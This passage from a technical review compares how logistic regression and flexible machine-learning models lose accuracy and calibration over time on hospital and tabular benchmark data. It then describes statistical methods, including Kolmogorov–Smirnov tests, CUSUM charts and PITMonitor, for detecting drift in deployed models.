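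EuroSCORE II came last in the study, with a composite of 0.541, but its figures look wrong. Its average prediction was about 3% among survivors and 12% among patients who died, or a little over 3% overall. The expected calibration error cannot exceed the sum of the average prediction and the event rate, which is about 6% here, yet the study reports 35.9%. The researchers may have put the score on a different scale before evaluating it. In any case, the newly fitted logistic regression shows how a linear model's performance changes over time when it has the same training data as the flexible models. EuroSCORE II does not show this because its formula came from other patients and earlier years.

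The patients changed during the test period, sometimes abruptly. The mix of urgent and planned operations shifted in late 2017 and again in the summer of 2018, and the composite fell at about the same times. Some of the apparent change in patients may reflect changes in record-keeping, because Dong and colleagues generally treated a missing risk factor as absent. If a hospital began to fill in its forms more carefully, its patients would seem to become sicker. The timing suggests that the data shifts and the composite's decline are connected, but it does not show which change harmed which model.

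### Studies in which logistic regression held up as well

Iwagami and colleagues (2024) compared how well boosted trees, a random forest, a deep neural network and lasso logistic regression predicted unplanned readmission to Japanese hospitals within 30 days. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* (Alabi, Akinpeloye and colleagues, 2025), a review of risk models for chronic disease, reports that on later patients the logistic regression had a calibration slope close to 1, while boosted trees and the random forest had slopes between 0.88 and 0.93. It also reports that the neural network underestimated the risk of the patients most likely to be readmitted.

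Boosted trees had the best Brier score, at 0.123, so their predictions were the most accurate overall, even though another model had a steadier slope.

It's hard to say how much of the difference in slopes is due to time. A slope below 1 on later patients can mean that a model has drifted, or that it was overfitted and gave extreme probabilities from the start. Only a comparison with held-out patients from the training years could distinguish these explanations. Alabi and colleagues also classify the shift as involving both time and site, so some of the miscalibration could come from differences between hospitals. They also misinterpret at least one slope, describing a logistic regression in another study with a slope of 1.567 as severely overestimating risk, although a slope above 1 means that the predictions are too moderate.

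In a Hong Kong study, *Can machine learning support infection control measures by predicting carbapenemase-producing Enterobacterales colonization*, Wong, Chiu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which newly admitted patients carried certain gut bacteria that resist carbapenems, a group of powerful antibiotics. Using the records of one large hospital, they compared logistic regression with four tree-based methods on held-out cases from all years. They also trained new models on data up to 2022 and tested them on patients from 2023 and 2024.

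| Model | AUROC, random split | AUROC, 2023–2024 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient boosting | 0.598 | 0.559 | 0.039 |
| Logistic regression | 0.596 | 0.558 | 0.038 |

The two models' results are almost identical, but neither model was much better than guessing. The recorded inputs, such as age, ward and recent antibiotics, carried little information about who had the bacteria. A curve or an interaction has to improve predictions at first before that improvement can fade, and here the extra flexibility added almost nothing. The study is therefore a weak test of whether flexible models lose accuracy faster.

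The difference between the two columns also overstates how much the models aged. The share of carriers among screened patients rose from 0.37% in 2017 to 2.90% in 2023–2024. In a random split across all years, most carriers therefore come from the later years and many non-carriers from the earlier ones. Any input that became more common over time then helps a model separate carriers from non-carriers, even if it does not help identify carriers within a given year. A test on 2023 and 2024 alone removes most of this advantage. The rise in carriers must also have affected any uncorrected probabilities, but the AUROC does not measure this effect.

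Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, studied 7,773 rounds of fertility treatment at a Chinese hospital. They predicted whether the eggs collected in one round would lead to at least one live birth. Their boosted trees had an AUROC of 0.762 on a random test set. When they trained the model on data from 2019 to 2022 and tested it on data from January 2023 to June 2024, the AUROC was 0.712.

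Fu and colleagues also compared their model with a logistic regression that used four facts known before treatment, including the woman's age and whether she had given birth before. The full boosted model, which also used information about the embryos, had an AUROC of 0.761, compared with 0.691 for the logistic regression. Boosted trees with only pre-treatment information had an AUROC of 0.693, a difference from logistic regression that was well within chance (P = 0.72), so almost all of the full model's advantage came from its additional inputs.

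These comparisons appear to use the random test set, so they show that the two forms of model were equally accurate on patients from the same years, but not whether their accuracy would have fallen equally in later years. The way the study recorded births probably also contributed to the boosted trees' fall from 0.762 to 0.712, alongside the model's ageing. If a patient still had frozen embryos when the study ended, the researchers assumed that those embryos would not lead to a birth. Patients treated in 2024 had had less time to use their embryos than patients treated in 2019, so the recorded outcome probably means something slightly different for them. A model can lose accuracy on such data even if the chance of a birth depends on the same things as before.

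### Separating form, penalty, inputs and tuning

If the performance of a random forest and a logistic regression changes differently over time, the cause may be their flexibility, their penalties, their inputs or the way the researchers chose their settings. To isolate the effect of one of these factors, a study needs at least one pair of models that differ only in that factor.

The VA mortality study comes close to isolating the effect of the ridge penalty. The researchers fitted ordinary logistic regression and ridge regression to the same admissions, and ridge drifted less. Both models have the same linear form, so curves or interactions can't explain the difference. The choice of regression also affects the comparison with flexible models. The random forest looks much more stable than ordinary logistic regression but about as stable as ridge, so a study with only one type of regression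 could have reached either conclusion.

All the newly fitted models in the British study used the same inputs, so different inputs cannot explain any gap between them, though they explained most of the gap in the fertility study. However, boosted trees differ from logistic regression in more than their form, because they also have settings for the number, size and weight of the trees. Dong and colleagues chose these settings by cross-validation within 2012–2016. The experiments by Rubachev and colleagues suggest that choosing settings this way does little harm with around 157,000 training cases, but they did not use hospital data.

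Knowing only that a model is a neural network reveals little about how well it will hold up over time. In the VA mortality study, the neural network was the only model with stable calibration, while in the British study, the neural network's AUROC fell faster than any other model's. The studies used different measures, patients and outcomes, and the networks may also have differed in size, in the penalty on their weights and in when training stopped. None of the comparisons varied these factors one at a time, so the comparisons cannot explain why the results differed.

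Researchers could isolate the effect of a model's form by adding curves and selected interactions to a ridge regression step by step, keeping the inputs and tuning data the same. Austin and colleagues did part of this with their splines. If stability changed as these were added, form would be the likely cause. Researchers could test the effect of the penalty by fitting each version at several penalty strengths. They could also test boosted trees limited to one split per tree, which allows curves but no interactions.

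They would also need several cut-off dates, because each VA comparison used a single training year and the British study used a single training period. If 2006 had an unusual case mix, for example, regressions fitted to it would drift in every later year.

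## Benchmarks that compare model types on future data

Each hospital study follows a few models on one or two outcomes, so its findings may not apply to other data. A benchmark applies the same tests to many models on many datasets. Two benchmarks of tabular data, TabReD and BeyondArena, test a linear model and flexible models on later cases, but neither measures how fast each model's performance declines. Holzinger and Colletti measured this decline, but only for neural networks.

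### Industrial data from a later period

Few public datasets allow a test on later cases. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks of tabular models. Of these, 53 were collected over time, and so could have drifted, but had no other serious faults. Only 15 datasets included the dates needed for a time-based split.

The researchers therefore assembled eight datasets with dated rows. Four come from competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, and four from prediction systems at a large technology company. Each row describes one case, such as a loan application, a flat for sale or a grocery delivery, and has between 98 and 1,026 inputs. The researchers trained every model on older rows and scored it on the newest ones.

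The table below shows four of the 18 entries compared. XGBoost is a program for boosted trees. The plain network is a multilayer perceptron, which has no special structure. TabR is a retrieval-based network, which looks up the training cases most similar to a new case and uses their outcomes in its prediction. The table reports AUROC for the first three tasks (higher is better) and root mean squared error for the other five (lower is better).

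| Task | Linear model | XGBoost | Plain network | TabR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home insurance sales (AUROC) | 0.9290 | 0.9601 | 0.9500 | 0.9487 |
| Use of shopping offers (AUROC) | 0.5665 | 0.5763 | 0.6015 | 0.5943 |
| Loan default (AUROC) | 0.8168 | 0.8670 | 0.8545 | 0.8501 |
| House prices (error) | 0.2509 | 0.2419 | 0.2508 | 0.2820 |
| Restaurant cooking time (error) | 0.4882 | 0.4823 | 0.4820 | 0.4828 |
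| Grocery delivery time (error) | 0.5579 | 0.5468 | 0.5504 | 0.5514 |
| Car travel time (error) | 0.1709 | 0.1616 | 0.1622 | 0.1639 |
| Air temperature (error) | 1.7679 | 1.4671 | 1.5470 | 1.4666 |

The linear model came last overall, with an average rank of 8.8. Entries with nearly equal scores share a rank, so the averages are well below 18. The random forest averaged 7.8, TabR 6.0, the plain network 5.0 and XGBoost 2.9. Two other programs for boosted trees, LightGBM and CatBoost, were close behind XGBoost at 3.1 and 3.4. The best entry, with an average rank of 2.4, averaged the predictions of several simple networks that first convert each number into sine and cosine values. A single network of this kind averaged 3.8, and most of the more elaborate designs did no better than the plain network.

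The linear model's deficit varied widely. Its error was 1.2% higher than XGBoost's for cooking times, but 20.5% higher for air temperature. For house prices, it matched the plain network and had a lower error than eight of the other 17 entries, including TabR. For shopping offers, it beat CatBoost's AUROC of 0.5596.

Drift may not explain these better results. In the house-price data, the errors of a group of plain networks grew over the test period, which is when a simple model should start to catch up. But the networks' errors also grew in the home insurance data, where the linear model had the lowest score of all 18 entries.

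The linear model's better results also depended on which older cases the models trained on. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* reports results on the same eight datasets with Cai and Ye's method, which trains on the newest cases before the test period instead of keeping them for tuning. With this method, the linear model scored 0.594 for shopping offers and CatBoost scored 0.624. For house prices, the linear model's error fell from 0.2509 to 0.2435 and XGBoost's fell from 0.2419 to 0.2262, so the linear model's error went from 3.7% higher than XGBoost's to 7.6% higher. The linear model was again last in this comparison of 20 entries, with an average rank of 18.25.

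A fixed model's error doesn't always grow over time. For the loan data, Rubachev and colleagues trained several plain networks and used the disagreement among their predictions as a rough sign of shift. Disagreement increased over the test period while the error rate fell. They suggest that the outcome may have become easier to predict, in which case a newer model's error would have fallen even further. In the cooking data, errors rose sharply at certain times of day, which monthly averages would not show.

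### How a random split changes the ranking

Rubachev and colleagues also tested whether a random split would have produced the same ranking. They made three time-based splits of each dataset and three random splits with the same numbers of training, validation and test cases. On both kinds of split, they trained XGBoost, TabR, the plain network, and the network with sine and cosine inputs.

XGBoost's lead over the networks was smaller on the time-based splits than on the random splits for all of the eight datasets except loan defaults and car travel times. TabR also looked better on the random splits, where it beat the plain network on cooking times and home insurance, and beat XGBoost on air temperature. A developer who relied on random splits would have overestimated how much both methods would help on later cases.

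This may be because boosted trees adapt less well to changed data, or because they benefit more from information that a random split leaks. Suppose a burst pipe closes a main road one evening and every delivery in the district takes twice as long. A random split puts some of that evening's deliveries in the training data and others in the test data. A model that finds the right combination of district and traffic conditions can then predict the delays in the test set, although it would have had no such examples on the evening itself. Retrieval-based models have the same advantage, since the most similar training case may be a delivery made ten minutes earlier. Rubachev and colleagues mention both explanations for boosted trees, but their experiment cannot distinguish between them.

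The researchers suggest that retrieval may have done poorly because old cases were no longer a good guide to new ones, or because many noisy and overlapping inputs made truly similar cases harder to find. All four had helped develop TabR, a retrieval-based model, so the poor results are unlikely to reflect bias against the method.

XGBoost's smaller lead resembles Hand's prediction that a flexible model's advantage fades, but this comparison is between flexible models. The linear model was the least accurate on the time-based splits, which test models on later data. The researchers did not run it on the random splits, so it is unknown whether it would have been even further behind there.

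### Time and dataset size in BeyondArena

BeyondArena covers many more datasets. *Beyond IID* describes how 142 were selected from 1,128 candidates. The benchmark uses random splits for 103 of these, time-based splits for 21 and grouped splits for 18. In a grouped split, the test cases come from people, places or objects that are not in the training data.

The 11 models are linear or logistic regression, two types of random forest, three programs for boosted trees, two neural networks and three tabular foundation models. A tabular foundation model is a network already trained on a large number of tables. To make predictions for a new table, it takes the table's training rows as input and keeps its weights unchanged. The researchers tried 25 settings for each of the eight conventional models and also combined the best settings into an ensemble. They used the foundation models without tuning.

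The benchmark summarises the results as Elo ratings, a system devised for chess. The ratings come from comparing every pair of models on every dataset. On the usual scale, model A with rating R<sub>A</sub> has the lower error with probability

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

XGBoost with its default settings has a rating of 1,000 by definition. A second measure, improvability, is the percentage by which a model's error would have to fall to equal that of the best model on the same data. The following are the results for the best-rated version of seven models over all 142 datasets:

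| Model | Elo rating | Improvability | Datasets won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1283 | 10.3% | 9.9 |
| TabPFN-2.6 (foundation model) | 1224 | 9.6% | 24.5 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1208 | 12.4% | 6.4 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1188 | 12.7% | 5.7 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1138 | 14.6% | 2.9 |
| Random forest | 962 | 19.4% | 0.8 |
| Linear model | 889 | 26.3% | 2.0 |

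The ratings imply that the linear model would beat RealMLP in about 9% of comparisons and LightGBM in about 15%. Even so, its three versions (default, tuned and ensembled) were together the best on 5.8 of the 142 datasets, compared with 2.2 for the three versions of the random forest. The counts are fractional because different models can win on different splits of the same dataset. The random forest was more reliable on average than the linear model, which did either very well or very badly.

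These ratings mostly reflect accuracy on cases from the same period as the training data, because only 21 of the 142 datasets have time-based splits. On those 21, the ensembled version of RealMLP had the best average rank. On the 103 datasets with random splits, the foundation model TabICLv2 was best.

This could be because foundation models perform poorly when data change over time, or because the datasets with time-based splits are much larger. Of these datasets, 57% have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others, and foundation models generally do worse on large tables. The researchers used a regression to separate the two effects. It used eight properties of each dataset, including its size and type of split, to predict the best foundation model's rank among 28 entries.

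| Property | Change in rank, property alone | Change in rank, all eight properties together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time-based split | 3.8 places worse | 0.2 places worse (p = 0.91) |
| Grouped split | 6.4 places worse | 5.9 places worse (p < 0.001) |
| Over 100,000 training rows | 9.3 places worse | 8.0 places worse (p < 0.001) |

Once the regression accounts for size, a time-based split has no significant effect on the best foundation model's rank. Only 21 datasets have such a split, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 2.8 places better to 3.1 places worse. Ranks also measure only relative performance, so they would not change if later data made every model 10% less accurate.

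The tests also cover much shorter periods than the hospital studies. The refit horizon, and therefore the test period, was usually measured in days or months. It averaged about 12 days for datasets measured in days and just under four months for those measured in months. A heart-surgery model that a hospital uses unchanged for ten years could behave quite differently.

BeyondArena and TabReD are not independent evidence either, because seven of BeyondArena's 21 datasets with time-based splits are also in TabReD. The remaining TabReD dataset, on home insurance, is in BeyondArena too, but with a random split, evidently because the two groups of researchers disagreed about how an insurer would use the predictions.

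In *Beyond IID*, several of BeyondArena's creators declare an interest in the results. Four of the ten work with Prior Labs, a company that develops tabular foundation models. Two of the ten helped to develop TabPFN-2.6, two helped to develop TabICLv2, and one of the TabICLv2 developers also worked on RealMLP. These three models have the first, second and fifth best ratings. However, the paper's main finding is that foundation models fall behind on large and grouped data. The code and data are public, so other researchers can check the ranking.

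### Accurate networks and stable networks

Holzinger and Colletti compared types of network with different amounts of built-in structure. In the yearbook study, the convolutional networks can detect a pattern anywhere in a portrait, while the plain networks treat the portrait as a list of pixels, with no built-in information about how they are arranged.

The most accurate networks had the largest drops in accuracy. The medium-sized convolutional network lost 13.9 percentage points, slightly more than the large one and almost twice as much as the smallest plain network. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that best separate men from women in one period are also the first to stop being useful when hairstyles, clothes and photographs change.

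Measuring accuracy relative to guessing, which would be right about half the time, changes the comparison. The large convolutional network started 42.7 points above guessing and lost 13.7 of them, or 32%. The small plain network started 19.4 points above guessing and lost 7.1, or 37%. The large network therefore lost more percentage points, but the small network lost a slightly larger share of its initial advantage over guessing.

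The gap between the networks also narrowed with time. When Holzinger and Colletti plotted accuracy against years since the end of the training data, the convolutional networks started near 90% and declined most steeply. The ranking changed in the most distant years, but by then all the networks were close to chance accuracy, so the change would hardly matter to a user.

The researchers also mapped which pixels most affected each network's output. With training data up to 1950, the convolutional network was most sensitive to pixels scattered over the cheeks and mouth. With data up to 1970, it was most sensitive to two spots at the eyes. The plain network was sensitive to pixels across the whole picture in both cases, including the background. This fits the explanation that precise features go out of date sooner, although the maps show only where a network is sensitive, not why it fails.

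The Amazon reviews gave a similar result. Recurrent networks predicted star ratings best on reviews from the period they were trained on, along with transformers, which compare all the words of a review with each other. The recurrent networks also lost the most accuracy on later reviews. Here, measuring the loss as a share of the model's improvement over a constant guess does not reverse the order. Always guessing three stars gives a mean squared error of 2 if every star level counts equally. The small recurrent network lost about 9% of its improvement over that guess, and the small network that ignores word order lost about 6%.

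For recurrent networks trained only on the earliest reviews, error increased by an average of 0.242 on later reviews, about twice the average increase over all cut-off dates. These networks were tested over the longest period and trained on the fewest reviews, so the figure combines the effects of time and sample size.

The third task was to assign scientific papers to seven subject categories from their titles and abstracts. All four families of trained networks had an average AUROC between 0.972 and 0.981 on papers from the same period as their training data, and lost between 0.027 and 0.034 on later papers. No family was clearly more accurate at first or declined clearly faster. This supports the view that a network can lose an advantage from its extra structure only if it had one to begin with, as does the Hong Kong study of resistant bacteria, where boosted trees and logistic regression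 lost the same amount.

### Linear models on top of pretrained networks

All the networks above are nonlinear, even the smallest. The closest thing to a linear model in the study is a frozen encoder with a linear output layer. An encoder is a network that converts an image or a text into a list of numbers. Holzinger and Colletti took nine image encoders that other developers had trained on large collections of pictures, left their weights unchanged, and fitted only a linear classifier, in effect a logistic regression, to the encoders' outputs.

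On the yearbook portraits, these models were less accurate within their own period than the convolutional networks and more accurate than the smallest plain network. They lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points, which also placed them between the two in stability. Their smaller losses compared with the convolutional networks can't be attributed to the linear layer, because the models also differ in their pretraining. Isolating the effect of linearity would require fitting a linear and a nonlinear classifier to the output of the same encoder.

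On the reviews, the model whose error rose least still ended with a higher error than the models whose error rose most. The most stable model in the whole study was DeBERTa-v3, a frozen text encoder with a small trained output layer, and its error on reviews rose by only 0.043. But every frozen encoder started with an error of at least 0.806, so DeBERTa-v3's later error must have been at least 0.849. The recurrent networks that lost the most had a later error of about 0.824. An encoder's stability may also depend on the task, since DeBERTa-v3 was one of the two least stable models on the scientific papers, where it lost 0.065 of AUROC.

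Pretraining can also give a model information from after the period its training data covers. All the trained text networks in the study start from the output of RoBERTa, an encoder published in 2019. A model that Holzinger and Colletti trained on reviews up to 2014 therefore used an encoder pretrained on later texts. The researchers say the losses on scientific papers were small partly because the encoder's pretraining had already covered much of the later vocabulary. The losses would probably have been larger with an encoder from the same period as the training data.

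The study also does not show whether a network's design or its size causes the faster decline. The families differ in number of parameters, and on the portraits the smallest plain, convolutional and residual networks (convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers) all declined less than their larger versions. The researchers averaged over three to five training runs per model and did not test the differences for significance, so small gaps between individual models mean little.

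### Models that take the date into account

All the models discussed so far apply the same formula to every case, whatever its date. A time-aware model learns from the training data how the relation between inputs and outcome has been changing, so it can change its formula with the date.

The simplest method is to add the date to the inputs. Cai and Ye convert it into a temporal embedding, a list of numbers that represents long-term trends and repeating cycles such as weeks and years. A flexible model can then learn that an input matters more in December, or that it matters less each year.

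*Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* uses the date to adjust each input separately, because the same number can mean different things at different times. A salary of $80,000 may be high in one year and average twenty years later. If a person's salary relative to other people's predicts whether they repay a loan, a model that uses only the dollar amount will gradually become less accurate.

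The method replaces each input x with an adjusted value:

$$\tilde{x}=\gamma(t)\cdot \text{YJ}\bigl(x;\lambda(t)\bigr)+\beta(t)$$

Here γ(t) stretches or shrinks the scale at date t and β(t) shifts it. YJ is the Yeo–Johnson transformation, which changes the shape of a skewed distribution. For x of zero or more and λ other than zero, it is

$$\text{YJ}(x;\lambda)=\frac{(x+1)^{\lambda}-1}{\lambda}$$

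With λ = 1, the transformation leaves x unchanged. With λ = 0.5, it turns 3 into 2 and 8 into 4, so it compresses large values more than small ones. A small extra network computes γ, β and λ for every input from the temporal embedding, and is trained together with the main model.

Suppose all salaries double over twenty years. If γ falls from 1 to 0.5 over the same period, a salary of $40,000 at the start and one of $80,000 at the end both reach the main model as 40,000. The main model can then use the same rule for both years.

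Applying the adjustment to the inputs, middle layers and output of a plain network improved scores on the eight TabReD datasets by 2.09% on average. Adjusting only the inputs improved them by 1.83%, only the output by 1.02%, and only the middle layers by 0.26%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from adjusting the inputs.

The gain varies widely between datasets. The error for house prices fell by 11.2%, from 0.2641 to 0.2345, which accounts for two thirds of the average gain. The average over the other seven datasets is about 0.8%. House prices suit the method well because a shift or a new scale can correct for a price level that rises over time. The plain network was also a weak starting point. For loan defaults it scored 0.551, barely better than guessing, while the plain network in TabReD scored 0.8545 on the same task. The adjustment raised the score only to 0.553, so it did not fix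 whatever had gone wrong.

Stronger networks gained less. TabM, which combines many similar networks into one, improved by about 0.6% on average, and the network with sine and cosine inputs by about 0.2%. The improvement still gave TabM the best average rank of the 20 entries, 3.5, ahead of CatBoost at 4.4 and XGBoost at 6.4. The researchers write that this is the first time a neural network for tables has consistently outperformed boosted trees under temporal shift. "Consistently" is too strong, because the margins are small and XGBoost was more accurate than the adjusted TabM on three of the eight datasets (loan defaults, house prices and air temperature).

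The comparison also gave the networks an advantage. The researchers tested six networks with a temporal embedding and three with the new adjustment, but did not give the embedding to the boosted trees or the linear model. Part of TabM's lead may therefore come from the date information rather than the type of model.

A linear model could use the same idea. If λ = 1 and the linear model gives the adjusted input a weight w, the input contributes

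$$w\,\tilde{x}=w\,\gamma(t)\,x+w\,\beta(t)$$

to the prediction. This is a linear model whose coefficient and intercept change with the date. An analyst could get much the same effect in the salary example by dividing each salary by the average for that year before fitting an ordinary logistic regression.

Dividing by the current average also has the advantage of following the real change in salaries. In the formula above, the adjustment depends only on the date, and every future date lies outside the training data. If γ has fallen for twenty years, the extra network may continue the trend. If it does and salaries stop rising, the model will shrink them too much and treat people on an ordinary salary as poor. A time-aware model thus assumes that past changes are a guide to later ones, rather than that nothing will change.

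Methods that only try to make a network more robust have done less well. Rubachev and colleagues tested two of them on TabReD, and neither improved on the plain network overall. DeepCORAL treats nine successive time periods as separate groups and encourages the network to represent them similarly. Deep Feature Reweighting trains a network on all the data, then adjusts its last layer using the newest 20% of the training cases.

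Tabular foundation models can in principle learn about change from the rows they read. Drift-Resilient TabPFN (2024), by Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, is a version of TabPFN meant to learn temporal shifts this way. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* cites it but does not include it among the 20 entries, so the results on TabReD do not show whether it would outperform TabM or boosted trees.

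## Detecting that a deployed model has drifted

Once a model is in use, its owners can watch the inputs, predictions and outcomes for signs of drift. Inputs and predictions are available immediately, but the owners need the outcomes, which take longer, to check whether the predictions are still accurate.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks one input at a time. Let F(z) be the share of cases whose value is z or lower. The test statistic is the largest gap between the old and the new shares:

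$$D=\max_z\bigl|F_{\text{old}}(z)-F_{\text{new}}(z)\bigr|$$

If 52% of the old patients and 40% of the new ones are 65 or younger, and no other age gives a larger gap, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic D is 0.12. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new patients, a D above about 0.061 is significant at the 5% level. An analyst who tests 40 inputs at that level would expect two false alarms if none of them had drifted. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the threshold for D to about 0.086.

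Testing inputs one by one misses changes in the relationships between them. Suppose blood pressure used to rise with age and no longer does, although the distribution of each is unchanged. To detect this, the analyst can train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, using half of each group, and measure its accuracy on the other half. If the groups are equally large and nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time. The classifier needs to be flexible enough to detect such changes. A logistic regression without interaction terms would miss the change in this example because neither average has changed.

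Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared such tests on image data with artificial shifts, such as added noise, rotated pictures or missing classes. They also applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the outputs of an image classifier, with one test for each class. The table shows the share of shifts that each method detected:

| Method | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
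| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate tests on every pixel | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Classifier for old and new data | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Separate tests on the model's outputs | 47% | 70% | 79% |

The tests on the model's outputs did best, and they need no extra model. The classifier did poorly with few images, probably in part because half of them were used to train it.

### Harmless alarms and missed drift

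With enough data, these tests detect shifts that are too small to matter. With 100,000 patients in the old data and 100,000 in the new, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold for a single input is only 0.006. If ages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 years, a three-month rise in average age exceeds it.

Large shifts can be harmless too. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and evaluated it on photographs taken from the other side. Their tests for shift detected the change, but the classifier was just as accurate. The tests also detected a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. This shift didn't harm accuracy either.

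To find out whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest collecting the true labels of the new cases that look least like the old ones and checking the model's accuracy on them. This takes far fewer labels than checking every case, but it may exaggerate the harm because the most unusual cases are often the hardest to predict.

Failing to detect a harmful change is more dangerous than a false alarm. If a new treatment halves the risk of death for every type of patient, the inputs and a fixed model's predictions stay the same, so no test on either can detect this concept shift, even though every predicted risk is now about twice as high as it should be. Tests can also miss label shift. When Rabanser and colleagues removed some of the images of one class, tests on the model's outputs detected the change in only 7% of trials with 200 new images and 40% of trials with 1,000.

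### The sepsis alerts of spring 2020

Monitoring a model's predictions can give an early warning of an abrupt shift. Wong and colleagues reported weekly figures from 24 hospitals for the sepsis model that the University of Michigan switched off. From eight weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases until the week of those cases, between 8.5% and 9.6% of patients triggered an alert on an average day. The share rose to 10.6% the next week, 15.2% the week after and 20.5% in the third week. Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, so a simple chart of this share might have prompted a review a week or two earlier. However, a single hospital's share would have varied more by chance than these combined figures.

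The number of alerts would have been a worse signal. It was 911 a day in the first week after the initial cases, well within the earlier range of 863 to 983, because the hospitals had fewer patients.

More than a quarter of the patients admitted in the first wave of COVID-19 needed intensive care or died, and many of the alerts may therefore have identified patients in real danger. Wong and colleagues add that even accurate alerts can overwhelm staff, and that hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections.

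### How few events a month of data holds

Checking calibration requires outcomes, and serious outcomes are often rare. One of the two German hospitals in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* recorded 189,775 stays from 2009 to 2021, and 1.5% of its patients had sepsis. That averages about 1,200 stays and 18 sepsis cases a month. By chance alone, the monthly number of sepsis cases would usually vary between about 10 and 26.

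Suppose the true risk of sepsis falls by 20% and the model doesn't adjust. It then predicts 18 cases a month when the real average is 14.6, a difference that chance could easily produce. To have an 80% probability of detecting the change at the 5% significance level, the hospital must collect data until the model has predicted about 184 cases, which takes ten months. If the risk fell by half, 26 predicted cases would be enough, or about six weeks of data.

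Heart surgery is harder to monitor. The 42 British hospitals that Dong and colleagues studied averaged fewer than two deaths a month each. One of these hospitals on its own would need about nine years to detect a 20% fall in risk with the same reliability.

A test of the whole calibration curve can also find errors that cancel out in the total. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression that tolerates a few corrupted records* (2026) sorts patients into fixed risk groups and compares expected and observed events in each. The hospital needs to store only four running totals per group and can restart them every month or quarter to follow drift. In simulations, the test detected a calibration slope of 0.8 in 99% of runs after 2,000 patients. At the German hospital's sepsis rate, 2,000 patients would include only about 30 cases, so detection would probably take longer there.

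### A control chart for calibration

A control chart adds up evidence from one case to the next, so it can detect drift that is too weak to show in any single month. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, adapted a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart to calibration. It uses only predictions and outcomes, so it works for linear and flexible models alike. The steps are:

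1. Check the model's calibration on data it was not trained on, and recalibrate it if necessary. The neural network in their example, which distinguishes vehicles from animals, had a calibration slope of only 0.17. A raw score of 99% corresponded to a probability of about 66%.
2. Choose the smallest error worth detecting quickly, such as real odds that are twice the predicted odds.
3. For each new case, calculate how much better this error explains the outcome than a correct prediction does:

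$$W_t=\ln\frac{P(y_t\mid\text{odds doubled})}{P(y_t\mid\text{prediction correct})}$$

4. Add the result to the running total, but never let the total fall below zero:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+W_t)$$

5. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a limit. To set the limit, simulate thousands of sets of outcomes in which the predictions are correct, and choose a value that the simulated totals rarely exceed.

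For a patient with a predicted risk of 10%, doubling the odds gives a risk of 18.2%. The total rises by 0.60 if the event happens and falls by 0.10 if it doesn't. If the predictions are correct, the total falls by an average of 0.026 per patient until it reaches zero. If the true odds are double the predicted odds, it rises by an average of 0.031 per patient.

Franck and colleagues simulated a chart with a 0.5% chance of a false alarm at each time point and one case per time point. When the predictions were correct, the first false alarm came after 234 cases on average. When the odds had doubled, the alarm came after 37 cases on average, but one run in ten took more than 76. The predicted probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of the cases were events. Detection takes longer when events are rare, because each case provides less information.

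A higher limit reduces false alarms but delays real ones. As a rule of thumb for CUSUM charts, the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the limit, while the delay grows in proportion to it. For patients with a 10% risk, cutting false alarms to a tenth would delay the detection of doubled odds by about 75 patients. A chart for doubled odds cannot detect predictions that are too high. Franck and colleagues describe separate charts for predictions that are too low, too high, too extreme or too moderate, but each additional chart adds false alarms.

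### Adaptive windows and repeated tests

Another approach is to measure calibration only on recent cases. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, which describes models for COVID-19 patients, notes that a short window follows changes quickly but may hold too few cases, while a long one reacts late. The researchers chose a window of 2,000 patients.

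An adaptive window grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change. After each new case, the program splits the window into an older and a newer part at many points and compares the average error in the two parts. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, the program drops the older part and reports drift.

Davis, Greevy and colleagues applied this idea to hospital models in *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating* (2020). Their system adjusts a calibration curve as outcomes arrive and uses adaptive windows to look for growing errors. According to the review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), the system also identifies which recent data are stable enough for recalibrating the model.

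Repeated testing causes false alarms even if each test is sound. If a hospital tests a stable model every month at the 5% level, using only that month's patients, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. With daily tests, it is almost 100%. In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) proposes PITMonitor, a method that limits the probability of any false alarm to 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

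For each case, PITMonitor calculates the probability the model gave to an outcome at or below the actual one. While calibration is stable, each new probability is equally likely to take any rank among the earlier ones. The method measures departures from this pattern as winnings in a betting game that is fair if calibration is stable. It raises an alarm when the winnings reach 20 times the stake, which has a probability of at most 5% in a fair game. It does not detect constant miscalibration, and it can raise an alarm when calibration improves.

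Farran tested PITMonitor and seven existing detectors on 10,000 artificial data streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after. The existing detectors used their default settings. In the table, ADWIN uses an adaptive window, and DDM and HDDM_A track how often errors are large. The local change began in a small part of the input range and spread in stages. Delays are averages over the streams in which the detector found the change.

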